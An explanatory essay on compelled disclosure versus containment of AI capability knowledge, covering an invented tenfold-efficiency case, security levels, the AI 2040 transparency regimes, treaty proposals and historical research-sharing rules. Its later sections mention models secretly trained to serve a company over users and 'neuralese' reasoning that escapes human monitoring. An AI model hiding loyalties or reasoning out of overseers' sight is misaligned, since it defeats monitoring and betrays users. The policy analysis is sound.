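# Compelled disclosure of AI breakthroughs and the containment of dangerous capability knowledge

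## Why do duties to share breakthroughs conflict with keeping dangerous knowledge contained?

A research consortium is a group of companies, institutes or states that do research under common rules. Those rules often require members to share their findings with one another, since few would fund joint work that gave a rival a private lead. Such rules are harder to apply to advanced AI, because some findings about how to build or use powerful AI systems become more dangerous as more people learn them. Biologists and weapons researchers have faced the same problem.

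In an invented case that later sections also use, twenty AI laboratories in several countries belong to a consortium whose charter requires them to share every breakthrough at once. A researcher at one laboratory finds a training method that reaches a given level of capability with one tenth of the computing power, or "compute". The laboratory's security officer orders the researcher to tell nobody. The order conflicts with the charter, although both were meant to promote safety.

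A tenfold saving is large but plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency at roughly two- to sixfold. At that pace, the field would take between fifteen months and a little over three years to achieve the same saving. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and at the top of that range the field would match the method in only about seven months.

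*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a simple model of the effects of such a saving. Let f(b) be the performance of a model trained with an amount of compute b. After the discovery, b achieves what 10b used to, so performance becomes f(10b). The access effect is that a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train now takes 10²⁵, so laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute can build it. The performance effect is that a leader that still uses 10²⁶ operations gets a model that would previously have needed 10²⁷.

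The access effect may be weaker than the arithmetic suggests. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), efficiency gains depend heavily on scale. An earlier estimate put a decade of progress at 22,000-fold, but the gain could be as little as twentyfold for runs of 10¹⁶ operations. A method that saves nine tenths of the compute in a giant data centre might therefore save far less in an amateur's small training run. This eases the concern about amateurs somewhat, but does very little to ease the concern about states. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models rivalled leading American ones on several benchmarks after training on about a tenth of the compute. New algorithms explain at least part of that result, but DeepSeek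 also had large resources, and analysts estimate that it spent well over $500 million on hardware.

Whether a duty to share conflicts with containment also depends on who must be told. Compelled disclosure is a binding duty, in law, treaty or contract, to tell others about a finding, whether fellow members, an authority such as a regulator, or the public. Containment means limiting or delaying others' access to knowledge. A duty to inform one audience can coexist with secrecy towards another. Barnett wants both. Developers would have to report capabilities and incidents to their governments, and a government that chose to restrain AI would also restrict research that makes general-purpose systems more capable. The AI 2040 proposal, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July, leans towards openness and would require laboratories to be more transparent. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues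 stress in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that laboratories can choose what to release, when, and to whom. This allows tiered access, in which different groups receive different amounts of detail.

A duty to tell "only the members" can still amount to slow publication, because the people who are told may leak the secret. Suppose that fifty people at each of the twenty laboratories need the new method for their work, and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year. If those chances are independent, the probability that the method stays secret for the year is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If only twenty people knew, it would be 98%. The one-in-a-thousand rate is made up, but the risk of a leak does grow with the number of people who know.

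### Four kinds of capability knowledge

The security officer is worried about what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea from which a well-prepared developer can work out the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent possibility that was already in print. Bostrom catalogued these risks and expressly did not weigh them against the benefits of information. Calling the tenfold method an information hazard therefore means that it could do harm, but leaves open whether the consortium should hide it.

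Capability knowledge is knowledge of how to build or train a more capable AI system, how to elicit more capability from a system, or what dangerous things a system can do. A sharing rule has to cover four kinds of this knowledge, which leak in different ways.

Model weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Nobody can memorise them, so a thief has to copy them. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) put the files of the most capable models at terabytes, a size that makes copying easier to notice, and observed that most uses of a model do not require free access to the file. That advantage is lost once a copy is out, because a model that may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train needs only a few to run. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. Even an honest owner who deletes a model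 has trouble proving it, because ordinary training leaves copies and saved checkpoints on many machines. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

An algorithmic insight is an idea that makes training or running AI more effective, and a person can often remember and repeat it. The tenfold method is one example. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways outsiders might obtain such insights, from stolen passwords to friendly questions at a conference. Experts at their workshop thought that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A bespoke training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to take than a trick that fits into three sentences. This evidence comes from the judgement of twenty experts and a literature search, and nobody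 has counted the insights that actually leaked. Still, a laboratory probably has no way to take back an idea once someone has understood it.

An insight also keeps its value for longer than a stolen model does. Stolen weights give the thief one model that is ready to run, whereas a method improves every later model the thief trains, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it or can sell it to someone who does. Containment protects the insight only until another laboratory has the same idea, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate could take anywhere from weeks to years. The security officer must decide today without knowing how long it will take.

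The risk of sharing evidence that a model can do something dangerous depends largely on the form of the evidence. Suppose the laboratory trains a model by the new method and finds that it can break into well-defended computer networks. That result fits into one sentence and spreads easily. The full record of the test may be more dangerous to share, since the prompts and outputs can amount to instructions. The laboratory can report the result and keep the record secret. It cannot take back the news, but the harm the news can do may fade. Computer security relies on this in coordinated vulnerability disclosure. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) describes how the finder of a flaw warns the maker privately and publishes after a delay that allows for a repair. Biology may offer no such repair. Pilz and colleagues warn that it could greatly favour the attacker, even against defenders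 with better models.

The bare fact that something is possible contains the least information and is the hardest to keep secret. Bostrom's example is the nuclear bomb, whose demonstration alone made others more likely to succeed in copying it. Similarly, a rival who hears only that a tenfold saving exists knows that searching for it is worthwhile. Outsiders may guess as much without being told if a member suddenly sells a strong model at a very low price. Clumsy secrecy can have the same effect, because, as Bostrom notes, an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable and invest in it.

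### Reasons to tell and reasons to keep quiet

The charter's drafters have good reasons to require sharing. Outsiders catch mistakes that insiders miss, a lesson that *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* draws from decades of computer security, with the caveat that open code is safer only if people study it. A duty to share weakens the motive to race, because a laboratory gains little from an advance it must hand over. It also keeps any one company or state from building up advances that nobody else has. Sharing also warns defenders early. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first at the developers with the most compute and to spread as costs fall, which gives everyone else time to prepare. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than a hundred participants, compares such cooperation to that of Boeing and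 Airbus, which compete over aircraft but share safety information.

The security officer's first reason is misuse, since someone who wants to attack computer networks or build a weapon gets a better tool for less money. The second is covert projects, which are hidden AI programmes run outside an agreement by parties that may use leaked knowledge. With the tenfold method, such a project needs a tenth of the chips and so has far less to hide. An agreement that caps training compute, as Barnett's does, would have to lower its cap and watch smaller clusters. Sharing also speeds up capability growth at the frontier, since twenty laboratories that apply the method at full budget all make the same advance. Wasil and colleagues add that indiscriminate release favours the reckless, because even if nine groups in ten are careful, the tenth may be the one that scales up and deploys. They also point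 out that a laboratory can disclose a method later if it stays silent now, but cannot take back a disclosure.

Although the asymmetry is real, it does not settle the matter, because silence can also do harm that later disclosure cannot repair, for instance if another member trains a dangerous model because nobody warned it. The argument about racing is even weaker, because both sides use it and neither has measurements to support it. Wasil and colleagues think that secrecy calms a race by keeping the number of laboratories near the front small, but they concede that this depends on the leaders being responsible. A defender of the charter would reply that laboratories race to gain secret leads.

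Warning defenders requires evidence of danger, as does much of the safety scrutiny, but neither usually requires the method itself. The analogy with software also fails for the method, because a software flaw can be repaired, whereas no repair exists for a more efficient way to train AI. Spreading the method even undermines the warning, because it leaves defenders less time to prepare. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, about the rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report, attackers with a hundredth of the leader's budget will reach the leader's present level in roughly four years. If they also get a method today that cuts the compute needed tenfold, they will take about two years, so defenders will lose half their time.

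The arguments from racing and from concentrated power do require sharing the recipe, because a member that knows of the method but cannot use it is still behind. Here disclosure and containment are in real conflict, and changing the audience or wording will not remove it.

### How much security a secret needs

Any plan to share breakthroughs with only some people depends on how well the recipients can keep a secret. The usual measure is RAND's scale of five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5. Each level describes the attackers a system should be able to stop.

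| Level | Attackers | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals who try their luck | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with fewer means but real access |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups, in standard operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
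| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop its attackers, but it is more cautious about SL5, where one could "plausibly" claim that the system stops most of them. How close laboratories are to SL5 is largely guesswork. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the site of the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to specify what SL5 would require.

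Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add a parallel scale for algorithmic insights, with requirements that apply more to people than to machines. At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. At the third, the organisation divides its knowledge into formal compartments, each with its own list of authorised staff. At the fifth, staff work only at approved sites, possibly with living quarters on the premises, their travel is limited, and no one may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The experts disagreed about whether the benefits of the higher levels justify such restrictions.

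Sharing the tenfold method among the twenty laboratories multiplies the cost of protecting it. Every member that receives it has to reach the chosen security level, because a spy needs to breach only the weakest. The strictest level also depends on few people knowing the complete method, which conflicts with a charter that requires members to share everything immediately.

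## Should AI developers have to share all their research?

Some people who work on AI policy doubt that anyone can keep a training method secret for long, and would rather publish it. The most detailed proposal of this kind is *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In its year-by-year scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI research so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director and a former OpenAI researcher, told the legal publication Lawfare that a superintelligence would be better than the best humans at everything, while also being faster and cheaper.

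The scenario is a recommendation, and its authors do not expect governments to follow it. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that five of the six authors put the chance of "Plan A" at between 3 and 15%. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo, give 5 to 20% for Plan A or something like it. However, the group's previous scenario reached Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios.

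In the scenario, the deal starts in 2029 with a pause on all new training runs. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, and each side sends inspectors to the other. Most of the world joins within the year, forming what members call the Consortium. Research resumes in 2030 under four principles, which Kokotajlo summarised for Rodriguez and Cox. The members avoid runaway cycles in which AI improves AI, publish nearly all research, spread the technology widely, and keep progress reversible by agreeing to get rid of new data centres if the deal collapses. Each country still regulates its own companies, but the others can watch. This duty to publish goes well beyond the charter of the twenty laboratories, whose members need only inform one another.

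### Four regimes for research

Kokotajlo and his colleagues compare four ways to decide who sees AI research, and they recommend total research transparency, the most open of the four. A staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models for danger, explains the rule in Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*. Roughly, everyone can see whatever any AI researcher can see and run any experiment a researcher can run.

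Two kinds of data centre would make this workable. Inference data centres run finished models for customers. Anyone may send a request, but only verified output from approved models may leave, which keeps the weights inside. R&D data centres host the experiments and training runs that produce new models. Technology companies still own them, but American and Chinese auditors use monitoring devices to help make sure every company logs what it does.

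The R&D site sorts its information into three databases. An opaque internal database holds the model weights, the numbers a model computes while it runs, and some of the training data and training-run settings. No human can view it, including the company's staff. A transparent internal database holds the rest, including code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. Only people inside the site can read it directly, but anyone outside can request material from it. A transparent public database records whatever enters or leaves the site, so everyone can see the answer to each request. Members of the public can also buy computing time at the site, experiment on half-trained models, or have an AI search the internal records and write a report.

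Outgoing data is capped at about one megabyte per second, and users bid for that bandwidth in a running auction. The cap is mainly meant to protect the weights, but it would not protect them very well on its own. At that rate, a terabyte of weights takes about eleven and a half days to send, so a thief who controlled the whole channel could have a model within weeks. In practice, the thief would also have to outbid everyone else and hide the file in a public record. The cap is therefore intended as one of several layers of defence. It would not stop an algorithmic insight from getting out, because a three-hundred-character description of the tenfold method could be sent in less than a thousandth of a second.

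This design has no setting for material that only a few trusted people should read, such as records of dangerous tests. Suppose a laboratory's log contains the prompts and reasoning with which a model broke into a well-defended network. Such material normally belongs in the database that the public can query. The laboratory could move the log to the opaque database, but then no human could read it, so no outside scientist could check the result.

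Filtered transparency puts a guarded boundary around the researchers and the computers. Model weights may leave for the inference data centres, and reports may leave, with some passages redacted, once American and Chinese auditors have approved them. The researchers may also leave, and the authors expect most leaks to come from them.

Under algorithmic security, researchers live on the site with the auditors and may not leave or communicate with anyone outside. Reports are also risky, because a clever insider could hide data in innocent-looking text. Governments and the public would therefore learn very little about what happens inside and would have to leave oversight to the auditors.

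The last regime is a halt, which bans AI research that needs large amounts of compute. Inspectors would enforce it by counting chips and visiting sites, without needing to see anyone's algorithms. The scenario includes such a halt for about six months in 2029.

### How much would leak?

By one estimate, about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total research transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. The estimate doesn't cover a halt, since that should leave nothing new to leak.

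A regime that publishes nearly everything would leak only two thirds of algorithmic progress, because the term covers more than ideas that are easy to copy. A new architecture or a better way to adjust a model's weights during training is easy to describe, and readers can copy it. Other progress consists of large datasets, large collections of practice tasks for models, software tuned for particular chips, or techniques that work only at great scale. Some of this would stay in the opaque database, and some would be of little use to a project with few chips. The estimates therefore depend heavily on how much future progress comes from easily copied ideas and how much from these other sources. The drop from 47% to 14% presumably comes from keeping the researchers, and what they remember, on the site.

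The authors acknowledge that these are very rough guesses. They are not security experts and would like to see forecasts from people who are. The guesses also don't specify the period over which the leaks occur, which matters a great deal. A covert project that learns 47% of the new methods within a month is in a much better position than one that needs ten years.

Efficiency gains multiply, so one way to apply the estimates is to the logarithm of the gain. If a gain G leaks with share s, a covert project gets a saving of G raised to the power s. Under total research transparency, the tenfold method would give a covert project a saving of 10^0.67, or about 4.7 times. This calculation is only an illustration and does not appear in the paper.

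| Regime | What may leave the research site | Estimated leak | Saving from one tenfold gain | Saving from three tenfold gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everything except weights and some data | 67% | 4.7 times | about 100 times |
| Filtered transparency | Weights, approved reports, researchers | 47% | 3.0 times | about 26 times |
| Algorithmic security | Weights | 14% | 1.4 times | 2.6 times |
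| Halt | No new methods to leave | no estimate | none | none |

The regimes look fairly close after a single discovery, but the differences compound. After three tenfold gains, a covert project has saved about forty times as much compute under total transparency as under algorithmic security.

The averages are also misleading about any single idea. If the tenfold method is a short trick, total transparency gives away all of it, and filtered transparency probably does too, once a researcher goes home and talks. If it is a bulky system that works only on one company's chips, much less of it would be useful elsewhere under any regime. A security officer worried about a short trick therefore has little reason to be reassured by filtered transparency. Only algorithmic security or a halt would do much to contain such an idea, and a halt would do so by preventing the research.

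What a covert project could do with leaked methods depends on how many chips it has. The authors assume that it would have the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia. The world would have about 200 million at the start of 2029, with roughly half of them in AI research. A 4.7-fold saving in computing would let the covert project do what once took 2.3 million chips, but that is little more than 2% of what the open projects would have, and they would have the new method too.

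This comparison is reassuring only as long as the open projects keep advancing. In the scenario, the Consortium stops raising capabilities in 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field. From then on, every leaked method helps a covert project catch up. The scenario's answer is that better lie detectors and better ways of checking data centres would make members very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. That may be right, but it makes the safety of publishing today depend on detection tools that still need to be perfected.

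### Why publish anyway?

These advocates accept this help to covert projects because they fear bad regulation more. Officials would have to decide which training methods are safe enough to use. Companies would support their proposals with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system will not cause unacceptable harm. If the research stays secret, a handful of officials must judge these arguments, and the only experts with current information work for the companies under review. Officials could consult academics and rival companies. Rivals would gladly report one another's recklessness, but they would also share an interest in light rules for the whole industry. Publication would let anyone look for mistakes in a safety case, and would give courts and legislatures information they could use to check the regulators' decisions.

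Planned Obsolescence adds, from METR's own work, that evaluators with restricted information have to know in advance which questions to ask. With open records, they could come across dangers nobody had thought of. They could also see directly whether a company was obeying a rule, so the rule would not need to anticipate every evasion.

This is the best argument for publication, and it goes further than the usual case for warning people. Someone who judges a safety case often needs the training recipe, even though defenders can manage without it. If the tenfold method saves compute by having a model reason in a form that no human can read, an assessor who hears only about the savings would miss the danger. So someone outside the laboratory should see the method, but that doesn't mean it should be public. The objection that governments may choose the wrong experts is a reason for a broad panel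 at least as much as for publication.

Their argument about racing also applies to how models reason. Leading models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, and many researchers value this because it lets people monitor the models. A company might do better with a model that reasons in streams of numbers, which researchers call "neuralese". Perhaps no company wants to go first, but each has reason to explore the idea in case a competitor does. Under total transparency, each company could see that nobody else was making a serious attempt, and it would gain little from an advantage it had to share immediately. Under secret government audits, a company could keep the advantage and would have a motive to persuade the auditors that neuralese was harmless.

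Critics reasonably reply that whoever discovers a method still gets to use it first, and a short lead may be worth a lot. Their more important reply is that the history of AI suggests sharing speeds up discovery. Google published the transformer, for example, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. A duty to publish might well make companies spend less on searching for breakthroughs, but it would also let every researcher build on everyone else's results. Nobody in this debate offers evidence on which effect is larger. That would weaken a charter that relied on sharing alone to calm a race, but the plan does not depend on the answer, because regulators would also limit the pace of algorithmic progress directly.

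The remaining argument for disclosure is that it could expose hidden loyalties. A company could train a model to secretly serve the company's interests while appearing to serve its users, and a government could order the company to do so. Outsiders could detect this if every training step were on record. Planned Obsolescence stresses how much this matters once governments and militaries depend on AI systems.

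The authors think publication would all but end this threat, which seems too strong. Most of the training data would sit in the opaque database, where only AI auditors could examine it, and those auditors would have to be trustworthy. Total transparency would also publish a model's code but hide its weights, and some critics say the weights reveal more about the model. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, makes up a growing share of training, and the code for it may not show what the model learned. Publication would still make a hidden loyalty harder to plant, since the people planting it would have to keep every trace out of a public record.

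### What the authors concede

Kokotajlo and his colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks besides helping covert projects. Laboratories that cannot hide embarrassing results may avoid experiments that could produce them, such as tests of whether their models misbehave. The group also expects objections from much of the US executive branch and from leading companies, which would lose the methods that set them apart. The METR employee agrees that the policy would wipe out enormously valuable intellectual property and give up a large part of the American lead over China. Some people at the leading companies nevertheless like the idea. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI praising the push for more transparency and wider distribution.

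Kokotajlo has since told Lawfare that he regretted a scenario in which nothing important happens before the deal with China, and that serious regulation at home should probably come first. That order makes the plan harder to carry out. One country can start a slowdown alone, and according to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo even expects an American slowdown to slow China, because Chinese progress largely follows American progress. But if the United States published its research alone, China would receive the American methods at once and owe nothing in return. A duty to share everything therefore depends on the international deal more than the other parts of the plan do. The plan's authors do not insist on this duty, and say that filtered transparency would also be compatible with Plan A. The METR employee expects the world to end up with a more limited system built on outside auditors.

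The paper also bases its case on the difficulty of secrecy, saying it is incredibly hard to protect algorithmic secrets at SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable states. RAND agrees that insights are harder to protect than weights, but calls the problem "not intractable". The paper's own figures support RAND's view. If algorithmic security would hold leaks to 14%, strict confinement works fairly well as containment. But it removes outside oversight and requires researchers to accept something close to internment.

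Plan A's main protection against leaks is to have fewer breakthroughs. The Consortium would steer companies towards bigger training runs and away from cleverer methods, since a government can switch off a data centre but cannot make people forget an algorithm. Where companies do improve their methods, regulators would favour improvements that are hard to pass on, such as large libraries of practice tasks. Plan A therefore combines the duty to publish with a deliberate slowing of discovery. The charter of the twenty laboratories also requires members to publish what they find, but lets them search for tenfold efficiency gains as hard as they like, so it takes on Plan A's risks without its main safeguard.

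### What happens when everyone can see a breakthrough

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, quotes at length an episode in the scenario that tests the plan on just this kind of discovery. In 2031 a Chinese company gets interesting early results in continual learning, which would let a model pick up new skills on the job from fairly little data. Because all research is open, companies and nonprofits around the world notice quickly and begin to argue. The technique would be worth a lot of money. It would also invalidate the usual safety cases, because assessors study a model before its release and this one would keep changing afterwards. American regulators want a ban, while Chinese regulators see no problem. The president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and eventually both sides agree to ban the technique.

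Openness does some good here. Without it, the company might have put the technique into products before anyone abroad had heard of it. Openness also lets independent experts examine the risk, and it lets the two leaders argue about a real result instead of a rumour.

However, containment fails from the first day of the episode, because any covert project learns of the results when everyone else does. The authors concede that this would be a huge gift to such a project. The later ban binds only those who obey it, so a cheat can keep using continual learning after the members of the Consortium have given it up.

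How much a published idea helps other projects depends on how finished it is. Early results still need many experiments, which a project with few chips would struggle to run, and inspectors could watch the large data centres for attempts to run them. This is probably why the ban in the scenario has some effect. The tenfold method is a harder case because the researcher has already made it work. Once it is public, a ban can stop members from using it but can do little about anyone else.

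The essay's main objection is that the deal has no procedure for deciding what to prohibit, though its author generally favours open AI science. The outcome depends on what most countries think, "weighted by bargaining clout". Because the plan would let the United States and China cripple each other's computing power if the deal broke down, an unresolved dispute could be very damaging. The critic contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system exists so that the stronger party does not simply win. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better one, and that even open research with case-by-case bargaining would improve on the present. The critic answered that officials in Beijing or Washington would hesitate to sign such an incomplete deal.

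A decision procedure matters even more under a duty to publish. Under filtered transparency, a method could stay mostly contained while two governments argued about it for months, but under total transparency it would keep spreading. If the twenty laboratories had to share the tenfold method before deliberating, any vote to contain it would come too late, however quickly they held it.

Publication also conflicts with the plan's aim of reversibility. If the deal collapsed, governments could destroy the data centres built under it, but dozens of companies would still know the best methods. One critic fears that dozens of laboratories might then be able to build superintelligence, rather than one or two. The plan would keep many companies at the frontier because its authors fear a concentration of power. Whether that spread is a benefit or a danger depends on whether the deal survives.

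### Should the research happen at all?

A rival proposal is based on the view that the world should not be making these discoveries. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, drafted an international agreement to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and check how their owners use them. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

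The draft covers research because discoveries like the tenfold method weaken any limit on compute. Publishing the method would let others use it to undermine the limit, and keeping it secret would only delay this. Under the draft, the researcher in the hypothetical case should not have been looking for such a method. An agreement of this kind would still need a rule for accidental discoveries, because a ban on dangerous research cannot prevent all of them.

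In a reaction collected by thezvi, MIRI's Nate Soares called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future that anyone had spelled out. But he doubts it would work as written, because he thinks people who work with AIs on safety are likely to settle on wrong answers and press ahead. He thinks its best hope is to produce evidence alarming enough to make world leaders switch to a shutdown. Plan A expresses some sympathy for a shutdown but doubts that governments would agree to one or keep to it for long.

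Other critics would let some research continue but restrict who may learn about it. In the fullest version of this idea, only researchers with security clearances could work on advanced methods, and they would sign documents acknowledging that passing the knowledge on is a serious crime. The United States and China would each keep officials and scientists constantly present in the other's laboratories. The model is the long-standing American control of knowledge about nuclear weapons and military radar. Those controls aim to keep knowledge from foreign powers, whereas these critics mainly want to slow the research down.

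Critics are most afraid of a new kind of learning algorithm, efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. If somebody published one, tens of thousands of people and organisations might be able to use it, and inspecting large data centres would be useless. A less dramatic discovery could also cause trouble if it improved models that anyone can already download. Defenders of Plan A reply that most algorithmic progress depends on scale, and one of them estimates that about 90% does. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* similarly finds that efficiency gains shrink sharply in small training runs. But such evidence comes from methods the field already uses, so it offers little insight into whether a fundamentally different method, like the one critics fear, would also need large data centres.

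The proposal for cleared researchers has its own weakness. With their experts in each other's laboratories, the American and Chinese governments would both learn of an extremely efficient algorithm as soon as anyone found it, and each could then run it secretly on hardware too modest for the other to notice. The agreement would hold only if both governments feared the technology so much that they refused to use it even when they suspected the other of cheating. When a defender of Plan A raised this, the critic mostly agreed. The critic thought it was better for two governments to have the knowledge than for everyone to have it, but still gave a 95% probability that human extinction would follow within three years. In the critic's view, secrecy would only allow time for some unforeseen rescue.

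That number is one person's guess, but the exchange does show that secrecy between two governments achieves little after the worst discovery has happened. This doesn't support publication, though, because under total transparency both governments would have the same algorithm and could defect in the same way, as could everyone else. The objection is instead a reason to prevent the discovery, which the MIRI draft attempts and Plan A attempts more gently by steering companies towards bigger training runs.

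Defenders of Plan A also object that limits on what researchers may say would damage public judgement. Citizens and legislators would have to assess AI risks and safety cases without hearing from the people who know most, and a government could use the same powers to silence criticism of its own projects. The critic of publication replies that people have had enough information to recognise the danger for years, and that anyone still unconvinced will not change their mind because of another technical paper.

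The two sides disagree here largely because they expect different things to happen next. If companies keep building stronger models, somebody has to judge whether each one is safe, and the public cannot tell whether that job is being done properly if it knows nothing about the methods. Secrecy does much less harm if governments stop the research, because there are no new safety cases to judge. Heavy secrecy therefore suits a halt much better than continued development, where it would hide the riskiest work from most of the people who might object. Even a halt needs some compelled disclosure, because inspectors cannot stop forbidden research unless somebody is required to tell them what the laboratories are working on.

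## What have earlier research consortia required their members to share?

States and laboratories have formally required members of joint projects to share information since the 1940s, including in projects on nuclear weapons and uranium enrichment. The founding texts of five such projects differ in what members had to share, and even more in whom they had to share it with.

| Arrangement | What members shared | With whom | Main limits |
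|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, 1953 | The laboratory's own results | Everyone | States may withhold what they hold themselves, on security grounds |
| Bermuda Principles, 1996 | Human DNA sequences | Everyone | No security exception |
| Quebec Agreement, 1943 | Research on the atomic bomb | People working on the same part of it | A joint committee controlled exchange about large plants |
| Euratom Treaty, 1957 | Nuclear patent applications | A joint Commission, then other member states | Secrecy grades for defence |
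| Urenco, 1970 | Designs for uranium centrifuges | Three governments and their companies | Recipients had to keep the sender's secrecy grade |

### Publication at CERN and in the Human Genome Project

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has the simplest rule. Article II of the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The same sentence rules out military work, and the rest of the article confines CERN to basic research, mainly on high-energy particles. The founders could promise to publish everything because they had excluded the subjects that governments would want to keep secret.

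The duty is much weaker for the states that pay for the laboratory. Article III requires them to help the exchange of scientific information, but a state may withhold anything if it believes that sharing it would harm its security. If the twenty AI laboratories set up a joint institute under the same two articles, whether the tenfold method had to be published would depend on who discovered it, not on how dangerous it was. The institute's own staff would have to publish it, but if a government laboratory found it, that government could keep it secret.

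Article II also makes no exception for results that turn out to be dangerous. Particle physicists have been able to work under this rule, but an AI laboratory cannot avoid danger by choosing harmless subjects, because a method that trains a better medical model also trains a better hacking model.

The funders and leading scientists of the Human Genome Project, an international effort to read human DNA, were worried about private control. They met in Bermuda in February 1996 and agreed that all human sequences from large publicly funded centres should be free for anyone to use, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data*. Centres would release assemblies (longer stretches of DNA pieced together from short readings) "as soon as possible", and some would do so every day.

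The 24-hour deadline came from the funders. In April 1997 NHGRI, the American government's genome research institute, told the large centres it funded to release assemblies of 2,000 or more DNA letters within 24 hours. A 1991 policy had allowed six months. The *Statement on the Rapid Release of Genomic DNA Sequence* (1998) gives the same 24-hour deadline for assemblies of 1,000 to 2,000 letters. The principles were an agreement among the people at the meeting, and they became binding only when funders made them a condition of grants.

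The participants wanted to stop any centre from gaining a privileged position over the genome, much as the AI charter is meant to stop any member from building a private lead. Quick release also had practical uses. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the practice to biologists who studied the worm *C. elegans* and used daily sharing to check quality and divide up work.

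Under rules agreed at a second Bermuda meeting in 1997, a centre could reserve a region of the genome for up to a year, but only about three times as much DNA in total as it had released the year before. A centre that withheld its data would soon have been able to reserve very little. An AI consortium could adopt a similar rule, for instance by giving members shared computing time in proportion to what they had disclosed.

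The rest is harder to apply here. The principles covered DNA sequences and the notes needed to check them, but not inventions like the tenfold method. A centre that invented a faster way to sequence DNA could keep it to itself. The participants also didn't need an exception for dangerous findings, because nobody can build a weapon just by reading the human genome. If a 24-hour rule applied to the tenfold method, the security officer would have a day to persuade someone to stop the release, and the principles give nobody the power to stop it.

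### Sharing by section in the wartime atomic project

Britain and the United States tried a narrower kind of sharing during the Second World War. In late 1942 the Americans, who by then were doing most of the work on the atomic bomb, decided to tell the British only what they could use during the war. Britain stopped sending scientists, which slowed the American project, and the Americans then cut off all exchange. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill restored it by signing the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) on 19 August.

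The agreement set up a Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian. Members of the committee and their immediate technical advisers could exchange all information. Scientists could exchange information fully with their counterparts in the other country only if both worked on the same section of the research. Sharing information about the design, construction or running of large plants required a special arrangement approved by the committee. Neither country could share any of this information with a third country without the other's consent.

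The Americans read these terms narrowly. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, used the vaguer passages to keep teams apart. The British and Canadian laboratory in Montreal, for example, could see data from American research reactors but not from the production reactors at Hanford. The Americans also told it nothing about the chemistry of plutonium.

This arrangement suited a project with a division of labour, because someone who designed a reactor did not usually need to know how a bomb was assembled. If only four of the twenty AI laboratories worked on training methods, the same rule would mean that about 200 people learned of the tenfold method instead of 1,000. At the invented leak rate of one in a thousand per person per year, the chance of keeping it secret for a year would rise from 37% to 82%. But competing AI laboratories mostly do the same work. If all twenty train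 large models, they all belong to the same section, and all 1,000 people would still learn of the method.

It also does little against a spy with authorized access. On 4 September 1943, sixteen days after the signing, the Soviet agent Ursula Kuczynski reported the agreement's terms to Moscow. She had probably learned them from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British project.

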